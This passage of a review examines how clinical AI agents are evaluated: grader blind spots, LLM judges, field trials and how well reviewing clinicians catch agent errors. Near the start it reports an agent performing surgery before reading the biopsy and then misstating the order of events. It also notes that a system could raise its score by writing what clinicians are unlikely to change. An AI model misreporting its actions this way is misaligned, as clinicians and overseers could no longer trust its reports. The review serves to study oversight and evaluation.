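In a second test, four models managed ten of the cases from start to finish by calling tools. Only 11% of their actions moved the case forward, though this figure also needs careful interpretation because the simulation could advance only along the path of the real hospital stay. Another 53% were valid but led to nothing in the record. The 28% that the models attempted before meeting some prerequisite are more worrying.

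In one run, GPT-5.6-Terra performed definitive breast surgery before reading the biopsy report, which confirmed cancer. After reading it, the agent stated that the biopsy had confirmed cancer before the surgery. The log of tool calls showed the true order, but a grader that saw only the end of the run could easily have passed it, because the diagnosis was right and the account was plausible.

Ding and colleagues chose the 40 cases because they involved many difficult decisions, and half concern cancer treated over repeated admissions. Error rates in routine renewals could be much lower. But renewals also have prerequisites, and models were found to recognise evidence without using it, which is a good reason to test recognition and use separately.

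### Planting errors to test the graders

To find out what a grader misses, a tester needs runs with known errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, made 416 copies of 193 correct *MedAgentBench* runs and planted one error in each copy. One copy might multiply a potassium dose by ten, and another might delete the laboratory check that should come before the order. Six open language models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

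A judge that flags every run as unsafe catches every error, so Ghafouri scored each judge by subtracting the share of correct runs it flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. A score of 0 means the judge flags correct and faulty runs at the same rate, and 1 means it flags every faulty run and no correct ones.

When the judges were given only the task and the final answer, they scored about 0 on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of correct runs. This false alarm rate was still around 40% when they were also given the agent's tool calls, but fell to about 7% when the record system's responses were added. With the full run, including the agent's reasoning, the overall score was 0.75.

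The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that each grader caught. The benchmark's own grader has the answer key. The rule-based checker is a program that tests for things like the right patient, the right dose and a completed laboratory check. The judges saw the full run.

| Planted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 | 100 |
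| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Decision contradicts the laboratory result | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Agent reports an order it never sent | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All 416 errors | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The benchmark's grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because the final order was still correct. The same grader would pass the renewal agent for renewing lisinopril without checking the potassium if the potassium happened to be normal.

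The judges were worst at detecting misreported values, such as a potassium of 3.9 in the answer when the recorded value is 3.2. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had identified the contradiction but still passed the run. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered their score for detecting these errors by 0.18.

Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a medically trained version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, because they tended to miss the same errors.

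Combining the judges with the rule-based checker worked better and caught 97% of the planted errors without an answer key. This figure probably overstates the combination's performance. The checker's rules cover many of the errors that Ghafouri planted. Runs also counted as correct only if they passed the checker, so it could not raise a false alarm. Each faulty run contained a single, clear-cut error. Most of the correct runs with medication orders were scripted, and no clinician reviewed the ratings of how much harm each error could do.

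Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contain an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. In 10,000 runs, a judge that catches 85 of the 100 errors would also flag about 255 correct runs. Most hospitals could review 340 warnings, but staff may start to dismiss them after finding that three in four are false.

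### Do graders agree with people?

Planted errors come with a known answer. For most clinical judgments, such as whether a plan was reasonable, the only standard is what qualified people think, so a grader's verdicts need comparing with theirs. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a clinician finds 95% of an agent's actions safe and a judge labels every action safe. They agree 95% of the time, but chance would produce the same agreement, so κ is 0. Raw agreement becomes more misleading as unsafe actions become rarer.

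*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic on agreement between graders. Many of those benchmarks use a fixed program as the grader, which is consistent with itself but can still disagree with people. Caban cites a study in which two human raters agreed closely (κ = 0.835), the best automatic grader agreed with people only moderately (0.567), and a simple text-matching program did little better than chance (0.049).

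Caban also reports that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete statistic, or none. This figure is less reliable than the count of 26, which depends only on whether a statistic appears in the paper. When three language models repeated the classification, their estimates and Caban's ranged from 61% to 84%. Agreement on the classification, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.55, compared with 0.83 on whether a statistic appears. The survey's papers were also chosen to illustrate different failings, so the percentages do not describe the whole field.

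Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for any scoring that decides whether a system goes into use. The language model that matched answers in WARD just met that number, with a kappa of 0.80 against clinicians and a margin of error from 0.73 to 0.87. But it only had to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing, which is easier than deciding whether an action was safe.

### What an automatic verdict is worth

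A failing grade is immediately useful because it identifies a run to inspect. A passing grade is evidence only about the kinds of error the grader can catch with the information it was given. A pass based on the final answer alone is almost no evidence of safety. A pass based on the whole run and the health record's responses is fairly good evidence that the agent didn't act on the wrong patient or order a tenfold overdose, but poor evidence that it reported values correctly.

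A program should check any requirement that is simple enough to write as a rule. For example, a program can check whether the renewal agent looked up a potassium result dated after the patient started spironolactone, and a language model's opinion adds little to that check.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 renewals contain an error and staff correct every error the graders flag. At the 97% detection rate, three errors would remain. If the errors were all misreported values and the hospital relied only on a majority vote of the judges, 65 would remain. The hospital cannot tell from the graders' output which situation it is in, so clinicians also need to review a random sample of the runs that passed.

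## What do workflow studies and clinical trials show about agents in real care?

Field studies show that clinicians accept most of what language-model tools produce, and that they can reduce errors in the decisions clinicians record. There is much less evidence that the tools improve patients' health. Most of the tools studied only draft, ask questions or advise, so the results are indirect evidence about agents that take actions themselves.

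A field study of the renewal agent could answer four different questions:

- Does it save work? Staff might spend two minutes on a renewal instead of five.
- Do clinicians accept what it does? They might approve 98 of every 100 renewals it proposes.
- Does it reduce errors? Fewer renewals might go out without the kidney test the patient needed.
- Do patients do better? Fewer might have a stroke or dangerously high potassium.

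A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Staff can save time by checking less. They can approve a renewal because it is right or because they didn't read it. Most patients who miss a kidney test have healthy kidneys, so preventing that error may barely change how many are harmed.

### Accepted drafts and saved work

The largest recent figure on acceptance is the 97.99% "effort reduction" that *KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, September 2026) reported across more than one million patient visits in 13 specialties. Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex, which makes the system they measured. The system drafts visit notes that a clinician then reviews, edits and signs.

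If *g* is the draft, *f* is the signed note and *R*(*g*, *f*) is the part of the draft that survives in the signed note, the score is

*ER* = |*R*(*g*, *f*)| / |*g*|

with length counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores ranged from 96.8% in primary care and psychology to 98.9% in nephrology. These figures ignore changes to formatting. Counting those as well would give at least 95.7% overall.

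Despite its name, the formula measures how much of the draft survives, not how much effort the physician spends. A draft scores 100% whether the physician signs it without opening it or spends ten minutes checking every line and finds no errors. If the physician searches the chart and corrects the lisinopril dose in a 500-word draft from 40 mg to 10 mg, the score is still about 99.8%. Additions don't lower the score, so a draft that omits a penicillin allergy keeps its score when the physician adds the allergy.

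Kang and Zhang acknowledge that clinicians can sign notes that contain errors. They propose comparing the score with the time spent on review, because high retention with almost no review time suggests that clinicians are signing notes unread. But they publish no review times, and they omit three statistics that their own reporting standard requires: the share of drafts that clinicians signed, the share of each final note that the system wrote, and the spread of scores across visits. The spread matters because a 2% change overall could mean that clinicians altered ten words in every 500-word note, or rewrote one note in 50 completely and signed the other 49 unchanged.

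Two features of the system make the score harder to interpret. Each draft draws on the patient's previous signed note, so an old mistake can carry over from visit to visit and count as accepted text each time. Clinicians' corrections also serve as training data, and a system trained to avoid corrections can raise its score by writing accurate notes or by writing things clinicians are unlikely to change.

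The 97.99% is therefore evidence of acceptance among clinicians who chose to keep using the product. It is weak evidence that the product saved work and no evidence that it was accurate. Kang and Zhang want to apply the same measure to orders, where signing an unread draft is more dangerous because the order can go straight to the pharmacy.

Randomised trials can measure saved work better because they include clinicians without the tool. Kang and Zhang cite one by Toussi and colleagues (2026), which tested the same family of systems at several community cancer practices. It measured physicians' productivity and workflow and found gains in both. Kang and Zhang were two of its four authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

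*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a smaller trial, a randomised pilot in Japan by Takayama and colleagues (2025), which compared notes clinicians wrote with and without a language model. The model improved every measured aspect of note quality without reducing accuracy or efficiency. Better notes help the next clinician who opens the record, but they don't ensure that the patient gets the right drug.

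### Silent trials and AMIE

Before letting the renewal agent act, a clinic could run it silently. The clinic would send the agent every live request and let it read the records, but block every write action. Software would store the usual audit trail and each order the agent tried to send. Clinicians would handle the same requests as they normally do, without seeing the agent's decisions. Reviewers would then compare the two sets of decisions, ideally without knowing which came from the agent, and check what happened to the patients.

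A silent trial, in which the agent's outputs aren't used in care, exposes the agent to vague messages and incomplete medication lists without putting anyone at risk. It could show, for example, how often the agent would have renewed a drug that the clinician stopped. The clinician isn't always right, though, so reviewers need other evidence, such as later blood results, to settle disagreements.

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians would respond to the agent. They might catch its mistakes, or they might trust it and stop checking for themselves. The trial also cannot show whether patients would do better, because nobody carries out the agent's orders.

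*Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies published up to July 2026, lists silent deployment among the kinds of evaluation that remain uncommon. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) included a silent component. The study tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025.

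In the study, 100 patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers stored but did not show to the patient or clinician.

Eight weeks later, physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output established each patient's final diagnosis from the record. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and had ranked it first for 55. Other physicians rated AMIE's hidden plans and the clinicians' plans without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

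This is encouraging for AMIE, although the comparison has three weaknesses:

- The clinicians' plans were not independent of AMIE, because most clinicians had the chance to read its chat and its list of diagnoses first.
- With only 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the plans were equally safe.
- Nobody followed the hidden plans, so their safety is a matter of expert opinion.

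The openly visible part of the study tested whether the conversations were safe. A supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including potential clinical harm. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but supervisors stepped in with comments on three occasions, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The supervisor also spoke with every patient afterwards to correct any errors, so the study tested AMIE together with a physician.

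No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, by the 3/*p* rule used earlier for benchmarks. That estimate treats AMIE as a single system, but the researchers switched to a smaller model after 50 chats because responses were slow. They also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or did not speak English as their main language. Patients needed a computer or similar device because phones were not allowed.

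Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. Google announced its publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026 with a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Patients reported better attitudes to AI after using AMIE, and clinicians felt better prepared. But every patient used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group to show whether AMIE improved patients' relationships with their physicians. The study also could not show that AMIE saves labour, because each chat took up a supervising physician's time.

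### Fewer errors in Kenya, but no clear benefit to patients

The strongest evidence on patient outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the officer fills in the record. When the officer finishes an entry such as a diagnosis or a prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can then ignore it. AI Consult never places an order, so it is decision support rather than an agent.

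Researchers have studied it twice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Staff of Penda and OpenAI were among the authors. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers by chance to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Both studies bear on several of the four questions:

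| Question | 2025 study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Did it save work? | Not a main outcome | No: the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups |
| Did clinicians accept it? | All who answered a survey said it improved their care | Officers fully followed 19.5% of the red alerts that experts reviewed, and partly followed 57.3% |
| Did it reduce errors? | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) |
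| Did patients do better? | 3.8% were not feeling better, against 4.3% without the tool (not significant) | Treatment failed in 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool (not significant) |

In the trial, treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

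The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the odds ratio adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers was 0.77, which favours the tool. The two results can point in different directions because the trial randomised officers, not patients, which left the groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a slight harm. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

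Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. Other factors could have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange advice, a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work closely.

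Another explanation is that the tool improved records more than care. In both studies, physicians judged quality from what clinicians had written, so a tool that prompts clinicians to record more can make their decisions look better without changing them. The trial also measured specific decisions, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics or started treatment for high blood pressure, and found no clear differences, though some of those comparisons involved too few patients to be conclusive. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

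Acceptance figures also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Clinicians praised AI Consult in the survey, but the trial's experts found the officer's response to a red alert unjustified in 716 of 1,000 cases. They also judged the tool's advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of those cases. An officer could disregard that advice because AI Consult only advises, but an agent with write access might have carried it out.

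A tool can help some patients a great deal without changing the average much. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping catch a possible heart defect in an infant who would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment. One such child among thousands of patients with fevers and coughs would hardly affect a failure rate measured over 14 days. But a single case can't show how often the tool makes things worse, which is why the trial needed a control group.

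### What the Kenyan trial shows about harm

The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says the study shows that AI can be integrated safely into clinical work.

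In the paper's more cautious discussion section, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial could not detect rare severe harms and that the lack of a difference between groups does not prove equal safety. By the 3/*p* rule, no attributed serious harm among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, twice the rate in the earlier renewal example. Even this bound assumes that the reviewers recognised every harm the tool caused. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

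The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda. These ties are a reason for some caution, but the authors registered the trial, published its protocol and reported a main result that didn't favour the product.

### Following patients beyond the decision

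A larger and longer trial, in Swedish breast screening, randomised about 106,000 women either to screening in which radiologists used AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system analyses mammograms and people decide what to do next, so it is not an agent.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in image-reading work.

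The researchers went beyond workflow and accuracy by also counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and include tumours that screening missed. Finding more cancers at screening is less valuable if the extra ones would never have caused harm, and a fall in interval cancers is a sign that earlier detection is catching some that would have. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

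Even with 106,000 women, the trial's results were clear about detection but uncertain about what followed. Interval cancers are also only an indirect measure of deaths. A comparable trial of the renewal agent would have to count strokes, kidney injuries and hospital stays for high potassium, as well as correct renewals. It would need to follow enough patients for long enough for those events to occur.

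### How few agent studies are prospective

Some randomised studies of agents take place outside real care. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared an agentic version of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in a randomised, blinded study of 100 multi-visit cases. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than the physicians'. But the cases were scenarios in a virtual examination, so the study could not measure effects on patients' health.

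Google has started a randomised study of AI in real-world virtual care with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced the partnership, and its *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the study as ongoing in August 2026. The study could provide the comparison with a control group that the Boston study lacked.

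Such studies are rare across the field. *Agentic AI in medicine* cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. For agents in particular, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, mapped the evidence behind 29 systems and graded it in four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
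| E1 | Early tests, such as simulations, benchmarks or small feasibility studies | 9 |
| E2 | Prospective, non-randomised comparison in clinical work | 0 |
| E3 | Randomised or similar study of outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

The table may even overstate the evidence, because two of the nine agents in E1 were placed there based on observational claims from vendors or the press. The search ended in October 2025 and missed the most recent studies, but those would change the results very little. The Boston study of AMIE had no comparison group, so it would also belong in E1. The Kenyan trial was randomised and measured patient outcomes, but AI Consult would probably not count as an agent, because the map includes only systems that themselves change something in the clinical workflow.

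The 29 systems are a mixed group that includes billing assistants and a pharmacy robot, and a scheduling tool doesn't need a trial that measures deaths. But some agents in the lowest tier already make decisions that affect treatment. One, from Cohere Health, handles prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. The vendor says it processes more than 12 million requests a year and approves 90% of them automatically.

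## How much protection does a reviewing clinician give?

A reviewing clinician may catch most of an agent's errors or very few, depending on the kind of error, the time available and the evidence the agent presents. In several recent experiments, physicians gave up correct answers when AI advice contradicted them. A hospital therefore can't count on review until it has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch.

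The usual assurance about clinical agents is that a clinician approves each action. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe healthcare agents as working under near-total human oversight, and note that standard evaluations don't measure the work of catching the agents' errors. Other industries also depend on human evaluation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and so needs its own test.

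### The errors that remain

A simple formula turns the assurance into a claim that a hospital can test:

harmful errors reaching patients = the agent's harmful error rate × (1 − the reviewer's detection rate)

Suppose 2% of the renewals an agent proposes would harm the patient. If the reviewing clinician catches 60% of these, 0.8% of renewals still cause harm. If the clinician catches only 20%, 1.6% do. Over 10,000 renewals, that is 80 harmful errors in the first case and 160 in the second. If a clinic will accept harm in at most 0.5% of renewals, its reviewers must catch at least 75% of the harmful ones.

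Clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors when the agent makes fewer of them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for hospital leaders, warns that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will check the next one less carefully. If a developer cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% but detection falls from 60% to 20%, the share of renewals that cause harm stays at 0.8%.

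Real reviewers may relax less than that. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models error in nearly the same way, multiplying reliance on the AI by the AI's error rate. In one experiment that Tajima cites, people agreed with an AI about 75% of the time when it was 60% accurate and 82% of the time when it was 95% accurate. But the participants were laypeople predicting the results of speed dates, so the experiment is weak evidence about nurses or physicians.

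### Physicians given wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice because it comes from a machine. The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It enrolled 44 physicians in 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or ignore them. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

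Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given faulty advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

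The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on each was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice.

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Wrong ratings cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Clinicians also don't seem to need a favourable attitude to AI to be misled by it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians, whatever they thought of AI or its reliability, gave more doses of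 a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it.

Some of this may be deference to advice from any source rather than automation bias in the strict sense. In another experiment described in the same imaging paper, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI. The distinction matters little for patient safety, since a reviewer who defers to any confident suggestion will miss errors.

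The evidence an agent presents can make its mistakes harder to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with CORA, an AI system that searches medical sources and cites them. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change theirs. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

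The renewal agent could mislead a clinician in the same way. It might write "potassium normal" and link to a real laboratory result from before the patient started spironolactone. A clinician who opened the link might not notice the date.

The choice of denominator can make such errors look rare. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include assessments where the AI was right and this error could not occur. Counted the same way, the CORA figure would be 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%. But the error was possible in only 48 of those decisions, which makes the rate 35%. A hospital that wants to know what happens when its agent is wrong needs the rate among decisions where the error was possible.

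Better displays may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone or with two cues: the model's general benchmark accuracy, and a traffic light rating the advice on that case. Three of the six cases again contained deliberate errors. The cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, and Ghafouri found that models tend to miss the same errors, so the light could be green when the advice is wrong.

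### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many that are false or unimportant. Thongprayoon and colleagues attribute it partly to fixed alerts that ignore the patient's circumstances. Alert fatigue matters for agents when software decides which actions a clinician should check. If the software flags 90% of harmful renewals but clinicians act on only half of those flags, 45% of harmful renewals are caught.

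The recent evidence on alert fatigue is less direct than the evidence on automation bias. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did not fully follow AI Consult's red alerts, but the trial did not establish that fatigue was the reason.

Detection could also decline more slowly, as clinicians who no longer work through renewals alone become worse at spotting a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a Polish study of colonoscopy. After AI had become routine, doctors working without it found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without a randomised control group, so other changes could have contributed to the drop.

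A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment, but the results don't rule out a modest loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

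Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Finding polyps on a screen is also a different skill from checking a prescription. Still, an agent's reviewers may not maintain the detection rate measured at launch, so the hospital should measure it again.

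### When review adds errors

Clinicians often do better with AI than without it. In the CORA study, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a similar gain among 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 difficult simulated consultations. The doctors could suggest up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of cases with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the assistant's maker.

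That study also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations, with its output hidden from the doctors. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see its output and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors made many of the same mistakes without seeing the output, so agreement with a wrong answer doesn't prove automation bias.

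A randomised trial in real care also gives some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not, and found no detectable difference. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a wrong report.

A clinician working with AI can do better than a clinician working alone but still do worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians with conventional resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' performance, though physicians using it still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

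The counts that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to see where a team loses accuracy. They imply the following results for the 736 decisions:

| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for physicians who had seen its answer. As reviewers, the physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a detection rate of 34%. They also ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they kept their own first answer. The earlier formula leaves out this second kind of error. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *w* the share of correct actions that the reviewer turns into harmful ones, then

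harmful errors reaching patients = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If every wrong answer counts as an error, the first term is 8.3% and the second is 9.1% with CORA's figures. Their sum is 17.4%, which is higher than CORA's own error rate of 12.5%.

This does not mean that hospitals should remove the reviewer. The questions were multiple choice, the physicians had chosen an answer before seeing CORA's, and nobody could examine a patient or open a chart. A reviewer who knows the patient may catch what the agent could not have seen. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who was in the room can check the note against what they saw and heard. But according to the review, omissions may be especially hard to spot. A skipped kidney test in a renewal is one such omission.

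### Three forms of review

Clinicians can approve each action beforehand, review actions afterwards or step in only when an alarm sounds. Each arrangement makes different demands on the reviewer:

| | Approval before each action | Review afterwards | Intervention on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check every order while the patient waits | Regular sessions, soon enough to undo mistakes | Little on most days, but immediate attention when an alarm sounds |
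| Information | The proposed order, the chart and the agent's evidence | A full log and what the patient has already received | The reason for the alarm and all actions in progress |
| Authority | To refuse or change the order | To cancel the order and contact the patient | To pause the agent and take over its cases |
| Main weakness | Approval becomes a habit | Harm can come before the review | Errors that trigger no alarm go unseen |

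*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls for approval before every clinical order and change to a medication list. It accepts later review only if the actions are easy to reverse, too numerous to approve one by one, and monitored well enough to catch unusual ones before they cause harm. Sorting messages might meet these conditions, but renewing lisinopril probably wouldn't, because a patient with high potassium may take the tablets for days before anyone reads the log.

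A clinician's authority to reject an action is of limited use if the agent then repeats its mistake. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested what happened after an error in a clinical AI's reasoning. In its hospital cases, the AI had resolved the error by the next checkpoint 24% of the time without intervention, 26% after a bare rejection and 74% after a structured correction. But new potential harm was also more common after a structured correction (28%) than after a bare rejection (19%), so someone has to check the revised plan too.

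Reviewing every step soon takes more time than the agent saves. If a renewal takes staff five minutes by hand and the agent makes ten tool calls, approving each call at 30 seconds also takes five minutes. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 German clinicians, who expected agents to reduce routine administration but add monitoring and checking.

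Reviewing only the final result takes less work but misses errors made along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore argues that people must supervise agents while the agents work. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) suggests a more practical division of labour, with automatic checks before each action and human review of statements that the checks can't verify. The checks reduced serious errors in the paper's simulations. For renewals, the clinician would then judge, for example, whether the drug still suits a patient who has started to faint.

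Even selective review can require many people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, humans had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks.

### Testing the reviewers

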